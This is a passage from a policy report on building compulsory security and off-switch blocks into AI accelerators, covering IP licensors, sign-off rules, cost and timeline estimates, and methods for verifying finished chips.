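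CITADEL reaches the rest of the chip through wrappers, thin layers of logic around the circuits it protects. Many IP blocks already have a standard test wrapper, which lets a test machine reach their internal registers. Raj and colleagues extend this wrapper so the enclave can use the same access for security. In their example, the enclave reads tiny manufacturing differences from several circuits and combines them into an identity for the chip. It also sends unlocking keys to circuits that won't work without them.

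The enclave boots first when the chip starts, and it can hold the wrapped circuits in reset until its checks finish. If the chip's record shows that the maker has retired the chip, the enclave runs only a shortened boot and the chip stays unusable. A government that wanted to stop unauthorised use would need this kind of control. CITADEL shows that a designer can add it around existing circuits without redesigning each one.

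The team also extended its own design program to generate the enclave along with the rest of the chip, then used Synopsys Design Compiler to estimate the enclave's overhead in three small test chips. The percentages in the table are averages for two old manufacturing processes, 250 and 45 nanometres.

| Test chip | Extra area | Extra power |
|---|---|---|
| Simple chip for low-power devices | 17.5% | 17.9% |
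| Larger chip with several subsystems | 14.0% | 12.5% |
| MIT evaluation chip | 10.5% | 10.9% |

These figures are high mostly because the test chips are small. The enclave adds the same area to all three, about 0.76 square millimetres at 45 nanometres. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so the enclave would take up less than 0.1 per cent of it even at that old process, and much less at a modern one.

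The wrappers also take up area, but the totals seem to leave them out, because each test chip's area increases by exactly the area of the enclave. The researchers measured the wrappers separately at 12 nanometres and found that one added 0.7 per cent to the area of an encryption circuit and 5.9 per cent to that of a small input-output controller. The percentage is lower for bigger circuits because the wrapper doesn't grow much. Wrapping the large arithmetic units of an AI chip would probably add little area.

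However, area would be only a small part of a designer's concerns. The generating program handles only designs with a single clock and a single reset, while a large accelerator has many of both. The results come from synthesis, and the team leaves complex industrial chips to future work. The program can generate the enclave for a small chip, but an engineer must still decide which circuits need wrappers, divide the security functions between hardware and firmware, and build any special circuits they require. The chip must also be registered with an outside database at the factory, through a secure device.

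### Thousands of small blocks

A single enclave gives an attacker one target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip. Each block would control a simple circuit the chip needs, such as an adder or a data-routing switch, and stop that circuit if the owner lacks permission to use the chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

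Each security block stores an allowance of operations, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser signs an operating licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops. Old licences don't work because the block generates a new random number for each licence.

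Petrie estimates the size of these blocks from published circuits. Checking the signature takes most of the space, at about 9,000 logic gates. With four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. The random number generator needs fewer than 100 gates, so it barely affects the total. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the calculation is:

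- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

This estimate assumes that a given share of the transistors takes up the same share of the chip's area. The two can differ, since memory packs transistors more tightly than logic does, but the blocks would still be small if they took up 1 per cent of the area. The estimate also excludes the circuits that collect random numbers from the blocks and deliver operating licences to them. Petrie says this process requires sending out about 10 kilobytes of data, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks and 128-bit numbers, it would be 160 kilobytes each time. That is easy to transmit, but an operator who keeps a data centre off the internet may not want its chips to send out any unexplained data.

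The blocks' effect on timing could be a bigger problem than the area they take up. A signal has to cross each stage of a circuit within one tick of the clock, and an extra gate on a slow path can force the whole chip to run more slowly. Petrie suggests putting the blocks where signals have time to spare, but accepts that thousands of them could still complicate the physical design. Engineers could prove once that the block itself works, but they would need to verify its connections in all 10,000 places. Verification already takes up so much of a project's effort that adding 0.5 per cent more transistors could increase the work by much more than 0.5 per cent.

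A faulty block would stop a paying customer from using the chip. If one block in a million failed, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing a faulty one. Chip makers often switch off defective arithmetic units and sell the chip with the remaining ones, and they could handle some block failures the same way. A mistake in the design would be worse, because every copy would have it. Petrie's design also builds the authoriser's public key permanently into the circuit, so nobody could replace it on chips already sold. Petrie argues that chip makers already manage similar risks with other IP blocks. This is reasonable for ordinary bugs, but other IP blocks aren't designed to shut the chip down.

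Petrie's blocks suit automatic insertion better than a root of trust in one respect, because the factory doesn't need to load secrets into them. They contain only a public key, which can be the same on every chip. A tool could insert finished copies, and might even find suitable places for them by looking for switches on paths with timing slack. Tools that lock a design with a key already add gates among ordinary logic. The blocks would work as an off-switch, but they couldn't prove a chip's identity or location.

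Placing the blocks would still require the designer's cooperation. If a tool chose the locations without understanding the architecture, some routes through the chip might contain no blocks, and an owner could rewrite software to use only those routes. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks control every computing and data path, and expects that adding the blocks would take substantial work from the companies that design accelerators.

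### How a sign-off check could work

Under a sign-off rule, designers could add the block however they liked, and checking software would then test the result. The simplest version would use a hard macro, a block supplied as finished layout for one manufacturing process. Its shapes are the same in every chip, so the software could compare the design with an approved reference copy of the block and reject the design if it found no match.

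A block that arrives as RTL is harder to find. Synthesis turns it into gates and may mix them with the surrounding logic, so two chips with the same security block can have different layouts. The check would have to happen earlier, while the block was still recognisable, or someone would have to prepare a hard macro for each process. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, comes as RTL, so a sign-off rule based on it would need one of these steps.

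The government might not have to change the checking software. Layout checkers such as Siemens Calibre run a file of rules that the foundry writes for its own process, and the foundry could add a rule about the security block to that file. A designer couldn't avoid the rule by using a more lenient checker, because foundries insist on particular tools and wouldn't accept its results. The foundry would need to repeat the check on the files it receives, since the designer runs sign-off on its own computers and could alter the rules. Foundries sometimes waive a layout rule when a designer can justify it, so the government would need to say who may waive this one.

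DARPA has funded similar work. Leef's 2021 presentation lists a project called ARCHS, which worked on security rule checks for the RTL, the gates and the layout, but gives no details or results. Checking all three stages is sensible because each reveals different things, from what the designer meant the block to do in the RTL to what the foundry will make in the layout.

Finding the block doesn't show that it works. A designer who wanted to evade the rule could include an approved block and leave its output unconnected, or use it to control a circuit the chip doesn't need. The designer could also hold one of the block's inputs at a constant value so that the block always grants permission, or add a second path around it. The usual comparison between layout and netlist wouldn't catch any of these tricks, because it confirms only that the layout matches the designer's own netlist, which would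 contain the same changes.

Software could do a better check by tracing the wires from the block and confirming that its stop signal reaches the clock or reset of each arithmetic unit. At the RTL stage, a formal tool could also try to prove that no arithmetic unit can run while the allowance is zero. Both methods need a correct list of the arithmetic units and all the ways to operate them. The designer would normally supply this list, but a dishonest designer could leave something out, so an independent reviewer would have to compile or check it. That reviewer would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets.

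AI may help with this review. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (2025) argues that a chip's security depends on how its parts work together, so checking each part alone is not enough. It reports that SoCureLLM, a system based on a language model, found 76 per cent of the security bugs in three vulnerable chips, more than earlier methods did. Newer models can probably do better. But a deliberate bypass can be harder to find than an ordinary bug, because the designer can run the same checker on its own design and keep changing the design until it passes.

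The layout also can't show how the chip will be set up later. Manufacturers use fuses and firmware to turn features on or off, so a correctly connected block could pass sign-off and leave the factory disabled. Only tests on finished chips could detect this. The sign-off check would still be useful against companies that forget the block or leave it out to save money. Other companies couldevade the check only deliberately, and the design files would contain evidence of what they had done.

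### How long it would take

Design and manufacture account for only part of the delay between a new rule and chips in use. Someone has to prepare the block and the tools first, and the chip maker has to test the chips and increase production afterwards. The table gives a rough estimate in months.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the block and the software | 6 | 33 |
| RTL to tape-out | 12 | 24 |
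| Manufacture the first chips | 2 | 3 |
| Test, fix and reach volume production | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 26 | 72 |

In the slow case, preparation takes as long as the first two AISS phases, which were meant to produce a security system and some automation. The fast case assumes that the government approves an existing block and that vendors need only six months to support it. The figures for testing and volume production are also assumptions. On this estimate, the first chips would reach customers two to six years after the rule. If adding security still doubled the design time, as Leef said it did in 2019, the chips would take another one to two years. AI design agents might shorten the engineering work but would do less to speed up manufacturing.

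A sign-off rule would first affect chips whose designs are almost finished, which are the hardest to change. DARPA describes adding security to a finished design as nearly impossible, and Koblah and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the cost of dealing with a fault or security problem rises tenfold at each stage of development. The government would therefore probably give existing projects a grace period. If that period lasted as long as a normal design project, the sign-off rule would take effect no sooner than a rule about the RTL.

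Meanwhile, every new chip companies bought would lack the block. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. At that rate, the total would grow about sixfold during the 26 months of the fast case. Chips with the block could then overtake the older ones in total computing power within a year, but only if every new chip had the block and growth stayed as fast.

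## Can Arm and other IP licensors include the block by default?

IP licensors could include a root of trust in their products more easily than tool vendors could, because their circuits already end up inside customers' chips. Arm has included a security feature called TrustZone in its main processor designs for about two decades. But chip makers have to add keys, memory and wiring before TrustZone protects anything, and an AI accelerator may not contain an Arm processor. The blocks that link an accelerator to its memory are harder to avoid, but they have nowhere to store a key.

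### How TrustZone works

TrustZone divides a processor's software into two worlds. The normal world runs the operating system and ordinary programs, and the secure world runs a few small programs that handle valuable data such as keys. Suppose a banking app needs a signature made with a key that only the secure world can read. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a guide for engineers, describes roughly this sequence:

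1. The app calls a software library, which writes the request into memory that both worlds can read. A driver then executes a special instruction that asks for the secure world.
2. The processor jumps to its most privileged level and runs a small program called the secure monitor. The monitor saves the normal world's working data and changes the bit that records which world the processor is in.
3. The secure world reads the request and makes the signature.
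4. The monitor switches the processor back, and the app collects the result.

The app can't read the key directly. The processor labels every memory request as secure or non-secure, and normal-world software can't produce a secure label. In effect, each world has its own address 0x8000. The interconnect, which carries requests around the chip, compares the label with the destination's setting and returns an error if they don't match.

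The processor core therefore supplies only the label, and other circuits have to act on it. The table combines the components in Arm's guide with those in *Trusted Base System Architecture for Armv8-A* (Arm, 2020), which sets out the minimum hardware for a secure chip. Arm has since replaced that document with a newer one.

| Component | Who provides it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two security states and labelled requests | Arm, in the core | Keeps the two worlds apart inside the processor |
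| Interconnect that checks labels | Chip maker, possibly under a separate IP licence from Arm | Blocks normal-world access to secure circuits |
| External memory controller with secure regions | Chip maker, possibly under a separate IP licence from Arm | Reserves part of the main memory for the secure world |
| Boot code in read-only memory, and secure on-chip memory | Chip maker | Gives the chip a starting point that an attacker can't change |
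| Fuses with a unique key | Chip maker and device maker | Ties data and identity to one chip |
| Counter that only goes up | Chip maker | Stops an owner from reinstalling old, flawed firmware |
| Random number source, timer and watchdog | Chip maker | Support key generation and detect stalled software |

Arm's *SoC and CPU System-Wide Approach to Security* presents TrustZone as a foundation and leaves the chip designer to choose the other components.

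The chip maker also decides whether the finished chip is secure. Engineers need to inspect the secure world with a debugger during development, and Arm provides a signal that allows this. The chip maker should turn the signal off before the chip goes on sale, often by blowing a fuse. If it doesn't, anyone with a debugger may be able to inspect the secure world. Arm can't prevent this mistake through the design of the core, because the licensed core is identical whether or not the chip maker turns the signal off.

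TrustZone shows that a licensor can spread a hardware security feature through billions of processors. But it is a fairly weak precedent for a compulsory block, because customers wanted TrustZone for payments and for protecting films and music from copying, and those who didn't want it could run almost no software in its secure world.

### Could the IP licence require the rest?

A licensor could try to control the remaining steps by contract. For example, the legal notice at the front of Arm's 2020 document lets companies use the document to design and sell products, but the permission doesn't cover any part of a product that fails to comply with the document. The notice applies only to the document, and processor cores are licensed separately. But Arm could use similar wording in a core's licence, so that a customer could sell chips containing the core only if the chips also had an approved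 root of trust with properly loaded keys.

Enforcing such a term would be difficult. The chip maker and the device maker provision keys on production lines they run, after Arm has delivered its design. Arm (2026) lists its ability to verify the royalties customers owe among the business risks attached to its product announcement. If Arm can't be certain how many chips its customers have sold, it would have even more trouble confirming what is in the chips' fuses. It would need a right to inspect production, or attestation reports from finished chips.

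Existing contracts are another obstacle. Some companies hold an architecture licence, which lets them design their own cores that run Arm software. Arm gives them a compliance kit to test their designs, and in principle it could add a test for a compulsory security function. But it can't freely change the terms partway through an agreement. In October 2026, a Delaware jury found that Arm had breached its architecture licence agreement with Qualcomm and intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business with Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. Qualcomm had accused Arm of withholding the compliance kit, among other things. The jury rejected several of Qualcomm's claims and awarded only nominal damages, but the case shows that a large licensee will go to court over access to Arm's tools. Arm would probably want a clear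 legal order before withholding anything from a customer that refused a security block.

### Arm's newer security features

Arm's recent data-centre designs come closer to a complete root of trust. The Armv9 generation introduced the Confidential Compute Architecture, which protects a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the server. The architecture adds two security states to the two in TrustZone (Arm, 2022). The Realm state holds customers' protected virtual machines, and the Root state gives the most privileged firmware its own memory. The cloud company's software still starts and manages the virtual machines but can't read their contents.

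A customer would have little reason to trust this arrangement without attestation, so Arm has also designed a root of trust called the Runtime Security Engine. Arm's *Runtime Security Engine* describes a separate block with its own Cortex-M55 processor that loads firmware securely, stores keys and provides attestation. According to *Runtime Security Engine (RSE)*, part of the documentation for the open-source firmware project Trusted Firmware-A, the engine starts first, from its own read-only memory. It checks its own firmware, then the first firmware for the main processors, before those processors start.

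To control how a chip starts, a government would need a block in this position. Arm already includes the engine in some of its compute subsystems, which are large, pre-assembled parts of a chip. For example, Arm's *Built-In Security for AI-Powered Automotive Futures* lists the engine as the root of trust in Arm's subsystem for cars.

The data-centre equivalent is the Neoverse line. Taneja and Mondal's *Neoverse CSS V3* describes a subsystem with up to 128 processor cores per socket and support for confidential computing. Arm configures and verifies the whole subsystem and supplies floorplans for a 3-nanometre process. Arm connects the processors, interconnect and security features before the customer receives them, which removes much of the integration problem. Microsoft builds its Cobalt processors from Neoverse subsystems.

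Bundling would work better with a subsystem than with a single core. Customers buy a subsystem to avoid designing that part of the chip, and removing the root of trust would mean redoing some of the work they paid Arm to do. Still, Arm advertises the subsystem as customisable, and Nordic Semiconductor's *Runtime Security Engine (RSE)* notes that customers can configure the engine's secure environment for their own use. The customer must also load the keys.

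These subsystems are mainly for general-purpose processors, which run the operating system and send work to the accelerators. Arm also has some control over the accelerators. It says its Neoverse S3 interconnect products limit which parts of the processor's memory an attached accelerator can reach. But an accelerator such as the H100 has its own directly connected memory, and Arm's circuits don't control access to it. An Arm processor could block work from being sent to an accelerator, but the owner could then move the accelerator to a server with an Intel or AMD processor.

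### Roots of trust from Synopsys, Rambus and Cadence

A chip designer that doesn't use Arm's subsystem can license a root of trust separately. These products typically contain a small processor, read-only boot code, protected memory, encryption circuits, a random number generator and a connection to the chip's fuses. The buyer chooses which encryption methods to include, how much memory the block has, and whether it can run new firmware or only perform fixed functions.

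Synopsys is one of the main suppliers. In *Securing AI at Its Core*, Neustadter and van der Leest (2026) promote its security blocks for AI chips and show how they could fit into a neural-network processor. They write that "Security is not an optional feature", but Synopsys licenses the blocks as separate modules. A designer can therefore license a random number generator for encryption without licensing anything that could attest to the chip's identity.

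Rambus also lets customers choose among three tiers of CryptoManager products, which offer different levels of security for different needs, according to a blog post listed by Design & Reuse. A rule requiring "a Rambus security block" would have to specify the tier and the settings, because the name covers several quite different circuits.

Cadence joined this market more recently by buying Secure-IC, a French company that sells security blocks and tools for testing them. It confirmed on 30 October 2025 that it had completed the purchase. Synopsys and Cadence now both sell design software, interface IP and security blocks. Either could combine a root of trust with a memory or PCIe controller and adapt its own tools to help customers connect the two. This would be a more natural bundle than anything Arm could offer for an accelerator without Arm cores.

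### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Companies that don't want to pay for a root of trust can use Caliptra, a free, open-source block for data-centre chips. CHIPS Alliance published version 1.0 of the Caliptra specification in March 2024. Version 2.0 followed in July 2025 and added a larger security subsystem around the original block.

The current release appears to be 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced in October. Microsoft reports that it supports two encryption standards intended to resist quantum computers, with protection against side-channel attacks. The new subsystem also lets a device change owners, and the new owner can then approve the code it runs. This helps a cloud company control its own servers, but export controls would need a block that could overrule the owner.

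The project's four founders, Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA, run its technical committee. Major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote, according to a 2025 CHIPS Alliance presentation. If each company has one vote, a government that wanted to add operating licences to the standard version would have to persuade at least three of the four, all of which design AI chips themselves. Because the design is open, the government could publish its own version instead, but nobody would have to adopt it.

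The project has support beyond its four founding companies. According to CHIPS Alliance, speakers from Intel and Marvell joined the founders for sessions on Caliptra and a related project at an October 2026 conference. ABI Research finds that cloud companies increasingly use the block and that open designs are displacing proprietary ones.

A company can support the project without putting Caliptra in its AI chips, and there appears to be no public confirmation that any particular AI accelerator on sale contains it. Timing may be part of the reason. If designers started work when version 1.0 came out and needed the 20 to 39 months that design, manufacture and testing seem to take, their chips would reach volume production between late 2025 and mid-2027. NVIDIA also has its own working root of trust in the H100, so it has less need to hurry than a company without one.

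OpenTitan is the other well-known open design. Google and several partners launched it in 2019, and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, manages the project. It began as a separate security chip, and the partners later developed a version that goes inside larger chips. A separate chip can check a server's firmware, but it would be a poor way to restrict an accelerator because the owner could replace it or bypass its connections. Only the integrated version would suit a rule about AI chips. Caliptra is the more likely choice because its developers designed it for data-centre processors from the start.

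Caliptra may owe much of its progress to large buyers. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, spoke to engineers at the project's 2022 launch event and expected Microsoft and Google to require a Caliptra-based root of trust in the computing, networking and storage chips they bought. That was an early forecast, but the mechanism is plausible because a supplier can't easily refuse a customer that buys enough chips to fill whole data centres, and the customer can inspect the chips it receives. IP licensors don't have comparable leverage over NVIDIA.

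### Which licensed block could reach an AI accelerator?

To restrict an accelerator, a licensor needs a block that the designer can't easily leave out and that can affect the chip's computing. The table compares the main candidates.

| Licensed block | How a designer could avoid it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Arm processor core | Use a RISC-V or in-house core | Keys, and control over the arithmetic units |
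| Arm compute subsystem | Put it only in the server's main processor, or don't use one | Control over a separate accelerator |
| Root of trust | Omit it or design another | Connections to the arithmetic units |
| PCIe controller | Design it in-house | Keys, and control over work already on the chip |
| Memory interface | Design it in-house | Keys, and information about what the chip is computing |

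Processor cores are the easiest to replace. An accelerator needs small processors to start the chip and schedule work, but these don't have to run phone or server software, so Arm's large software library matters less. NVIDIA uses its own RISC-V designs for this job in its AI chips. RISC-V is an open instruction set, so anyone can design a compatible processor without an Arm licence. Even if an accelerator contains an Arm core, that core may lack the right features. According to Arm's guide, its real-time processors and some of its microcontrollers don't have TrustZone's two security states.

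A PCIe controller is more useful because the accelerator usually receives its instructions through it. Newer controllers can encrypt the data passing through them, so they already contain some security circuits, but they depend on another part of the chip to prove the chip's identity and supply temporary keys. A licensor that wanted the controller to enforce an operating licence would have to add permanent keys, boot code and a protected counter, or connect the controller to a separate root of trust. The controller could then block new work, but a job already loaded into the accelerator's memory might continue.

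The memory interface is probably the best place for a restriction. An accelerator constantly reads data from memory while it works, so the interface could slow it down without any connection to the arithmetic units. For example, an H100 reads up to about 3.35 terabytes per second. To generate text with a model that occupies 70 gigabytes, it has to read the whole model for each new piece of a word:

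- At full speed, 3,350 ÷ 70 gives about 48 readings per second.
- At 1 per cent of full speed, it gives about one reading every two seconds.

The owner could process many users' requests in each reading, but the slowdown would still make the chip almost useless for commercial work. A chip has only a few memory interfaces, compared with thousands of arithmetic circuits, so a reviewer would have far fewer connections to check and could more easily find the kind of bypass that worries sign-off reviewers.

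Customers would also find it hard to remove part of a memory interface once the licensor has delivered it. The analogue portion, which sends electrical signals to the memory chips, usually comes as a hard macro. If the restriction were inside that macro, the customer would have to alter an analogue design it didn't make to remove it. Putting the restriction in the digital controller would be simpler for the licensor but would give the customer more chances to interfere with it.

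This approach has serious limits. The memory interface measures data traffic, which is only a rough guide to how much computation the chip has done. The interface would still need a root of trust to check operating licences, and the designer could instead connect it to a false signal that always gave permission. To prevent that, the interface and the root of trust would have to authenticate each other. Licensors also sell memory interfaces for network equipment and other products unrelated to AI, so they would need to offer those customers an unrestricted version and stop accelerator designers from using it.

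The largest designers could still build their own memory interface, so a licensed memory block would be most effective against new chip companies and cloud firms with smaller design teams. It would be least effective against NVIDIA, which supplies much of the market.

### Would the licensors cooperate?

Licensors have good commercial reasons to sell more security. Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Requirements And Penalties Grow For Chipmakers* reports that companies will face fines of up to 2.5 per cent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect in December 2027. Liability normally starts with the company that sells the finished system, which then looks for the supplier of the faulty part. Nandan Nayampally of Baya Systems, which designs on-chip connections, expects contracts to include more liability and indemnity as a result.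 A customer facing these terms may be happy to license a proven root of trust.

A licensor could face larger claims if its block enforced compulsory restrictions. A flaw in an ordinary security block might let an attacker steal data, but a flaw in a block that can stop the chip might shut down a data centre whose operator has done nothing wrong. The customer would then expect the licensor to pay for the lost work. The licensor earns only a small part of the chip's price, so it would probably ask the government to limit its liability before agreeing to supply such a block.

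The price of the block itself would matter less than the designer's extra engineering work and the risk of losing foreign customers. Erik Wood of Infineon, a German chip maker, told Semiconductor Engineering that buyers of $2 and $3 devices will accept security costs of about 5 per cent. Five per cent of a $30,000 accelerator would be $1,500, which should be far more than a root of trust adds to the cost of manufacturing each chip.

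Some licensors might even benefit from a rule requiring an approved root of trust in every AI chip. Scott Best of Rambus says that only a large organisation can afford the five to ten people needed to follow security standards and get products certified, and that some of Rambus's smaller competitors can't. Rambus, Synopsys and Cadence would gain customers that had previously designed their own root of trust or gone without. Caliptra would limit what they could charge, but they could still sell integration help and extra protection. Rambus already offers a root of trust that supports the Caliptra specification, as described in Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs*.

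Without a rule, the first licensor to make a restrictive block compulsory would lose business to competitors that sold interfaces without restrictions. Licensors are therefore likely to offer better security voluntarily, but to include restrictions on the owner only if their competitors have to do the same.

Arm has a further conflict because it now sells chips as well as designs. In March 2026 it announced the AGI CPU, a data-centre processor with up to 136 cores, developed with Meta. *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that Arm is preparing to ship it by the end of the year. eWeek's *‘A Defining Moment’* says Arm will compete to some extent with its own customers, including NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. These companies would be wary of a compulsory block whose firmware or keys Arm controlled, because a competitor could then affect whether their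 products worked. An independent organisation would probably have to manage the keys.

Arm has more control over security in its own chip, the AGI CPU, than in a customer's. It can connect the root of trust, have the keys installed at the factory and sign the firmware, none of which it can do by licensing a core. But the AGI CPU is a general-purpose processor. Arm lists managing accelerators among its uses, and its announced customers include Cerebras and Rebellions, which make their own AI accelerators. Those companies will still decide which security blocks go into the chips that do the AI computation, whatever Arm builds into the AGI CPU.

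## How could outsiders check that the block is present, working and free of backdoors?

A government that required a security block would want proof that chip makers had included it and that it worked. Foreign buyers would want proof that it did nothing beyond its stated purpose. They would need answers to four questions:

1. Is the block in the design?
2. Did the design reach the silicon unchanged?
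3. Does the finished chip hold the right keys and firmware?
4. Does the chip do anything hidden?

| Question | Who could answer it | Main checks | What the checks can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the design? | Designer, tool vendor, foundry or independent reviewer | Formal comparison of design versions | Anything that happens after tape-out |
| Unchanged in silicon? | Foundry, or a laboratory with the design files | Images of sample chips | Very small changes, and chips outside the sample |
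| Right keys and firmware? | Chip maker, or an inspector at the factory and later a remote verifier | Supervised key provisioning, attestation | Physical tampering by the owner |
| Nothing hidden? | No single party | Review of an open design, plus all the checks above | Whatever the designer keeps secret |

The tool vendor can at most check whether the block is present, and it can't always do that. Its software runs on the customer's computers, so the vendor doesn't see the result unless the customer or the software reports it. The vendor never handles the finished chip or its keys, so it can't test whether the block works. If the vendor's software inserted the block, the vendor would be a poor judge of whether the software had inserted anything else.

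### Comparing versions of the design

To check that the block is present, a reviewer has to follow it from its RTL to the layout. An equivalence checker compares the RTL with the netlist. Layout-versus-schematic software then extracts a second netlist from the shapes in the layout and compares the two netlists, device by device and connection by connection, as *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026) describes for quantum chips. Both checks are routine, and *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) includes them in the sign-off of chips that students design.

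As with the sign-off rule, a designer can pass both checks if its own files already contain a bypass, so the reviewer should start from a copy that the designer can't change, such as the published RTL of an open block, and an agreed description of how the block connects to the rest of the chip. Using a second vendor's software would also help. If Synopsys tools produced the netlist, a Cadence checker could compare it with the RTL, and an attacker would have to compromise both companies' products to hide a change.

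The reviewer must then make sure that the foundry receives the same files. One way is to compute a hash of the approved layout and have the foundry confirm that the files it receives produce the same hash. This check doesn't cover the masks, because foundries adjust the shapes to suit their equipment after receiving the files. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends protected file transfer, strict access controls and a log of every change as the baseline for secure chips, before anyone pays for laboratory inspection.

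### Looking at finished chips

*High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (Pearce, Karri and Tan, 2023) counts altered or removed components and connections as hardware Trojans, as well as added circuits. A missing connection may be the most likely problem for a compulsory security block, and an inspector has to look at the silicon to find one in a finished chip.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 experiment that tested how well manipulations can be found by comparing chips with their design files. The researchers had four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes, and the design files for each. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one researcher made small changes to the files instead. The others had to find the differences without knowing where to look. They prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods, took several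 thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare every standard cell with the files.

They found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also flagged about 500 unchanged cells, out of more than 1.5 million. People could check that many by hand, but a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and would produce far more false alarms at the same rate.

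Dorschel and colleagues later studied the same images and developed a method that found every change. But they also found that each of the four cell libraries contained cells that look almost or exactly alike in the images but do different things. They swapped a few of these cells in a small processor's layout and disabled its access checks in simulation. An inspector with the same kind of images would not have seen the difference. Better microscopes would help only partly, because the cells are so similar.

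Designers can tell their tools not to use the confusable cells. In the 28-nanometre design, excluding them worsened area, speed and power by less than 0.05 per cent each. A tool vendor could make this the default, which would make the laboratory's work easier even though the vendor can't check the silicon itself.

The bigger problem is that published research is well behind current manufacturing. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering and analysing circuits from finished hardware. Only four covered chips with FinFETs, the transistors that manufacturers introduced at about 22 nanometres and that the H100 uses in a much smaller form. None covered the newer gate-all-around transistors. The researchers conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes. They also tried to repeat the results of the 30 papers that had released data or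 software, and succeeded with only seven.

These findings describe public research. Some government laboratories may be able to do more, since the equipment costs millions of dollars and its main users work in national security and supply-chain protection. But a foreign buyer might not accept a secret laboratory's verdict, even if the laboratory's own government does.

Microscope inspection also destroys the chip. This matters less when checking the layout, because all chips made from one set of masks should have the same circuits, so inspecting a few samples can reveal a lot about the rest. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, note that a block on the main chip shares that chip's mask, which makes it harder for someone to divert chips before the block is added. A dishonest foundry could still make a second set of masks and send the inspectors only chips made from the first.

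Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, proposes a way to examine the actual chip a buyer will use. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light. Huang removes the infrared filter from a digital camera, shines light through the back of the chip and photographs the reflections from the lowest metal layers. The chip can already be on a circuit board if its package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. An inspector would first have to remove the cooling hardware from an AI accelerator.

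At about 1.1 microns per pixel, the images can show large blocks and the approximate size of each memory, but not individual logic gates. If a modern process made the University of Florida's 0.76-square-millimetre enclave fifty times smaller, it would still be about 120 microns across, or roughly 100 pixels. An inspector could probably confirm that a hard macro of this size was in the right place, but not that its stop signal reached the arithmetic units.

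Huang suggests combining the photographs with a self-test that an attacker could fake only by adding a circuit large enough to see. Some changes to the transistors' chemical make-up would still be invisible to infrared and most other imaging. The method works best when the design is public, because the inspector then knows what the chip should look like.

### Supervising the keys and checking the firmware

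A correctly manufactured block can't prove a chip's identity if somebody else has a copy of its keys. Supervised key provisioning would put an inspector, or equipment that the inspector trusts, on the line where the chips receive their identities. There appears to be no detailed public procedure for AI chips. The threats that CHIPS Alliance lists for Caliptra suggest that an inspector would have to do at least the following:

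- Confirm that each chip generates its own secret, so that no factory machine holds a copy.
- Look for repeated public keys, which would show that two chips share a secret.
- Compare the number of certificate requests with the number of working chips.
- Check that the certificate authority signs requests only from chips on that line.
- Confirm that the factory has enabled the block and closed the test and debug connections.

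The count matters because someone could copy a secret into a chip that never requests a certificate. To find such a chip, the inspector would need to know how many chips the foundry had made and where each one went. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for checking compliance with rules on large AI training runs, recommends a directory of chip owners for this kind of purpose. Each holder would be responsible for the wafers or chips until the next holder received them, and the directory would link every finished chip's identity to its owner.

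Once the chips are in use, a verifier can check their firmware through attestation. NVIDIA keeps the list of approved firmware for the H100. A regulator would need its own list, or one from an organisation it trusted, and the attestation report would have to show that the security block was enabled. The chip must also block the installation of older firmware. Even then, as Shavit points out, an owner could wait until just before an inspection to install the right version, so the chip should report its firmware in advance.

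Outsiders can also run a very simple test of an off-switch by buying some chips on the open market, withholding the operating licence and seeing whether the chips stop working. If they keep working, the block has failed, but even if they stop, the designer could have included a bypass that opens only after a rare sequence of inputs. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine functional testing because it is cheap, but they don't consider it a substitute for inspecting the chip.

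None of this fully protects against an owner who has the chip in its own building. Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally expect that such an owner could eventually defeat attestation. But most physical attacks damage the chip or its package, so inspectors could visit data centres and examine a random sample of chips. They would check each chip's identity against the directory, read its records and look for signs of tampering.

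Inspectors can use a small sample if tampering is widespread. If an owner has tampered with 1 per cent of its chips, the chance that *n* random inspections find none of them is 0.99 to the power of *n*. About 230 inspections give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered chip. If the owner has tampered with only 0.1 per cent, it takes about 2,300. For a large fleet, these numbers barely depend on how many chips the owner has.

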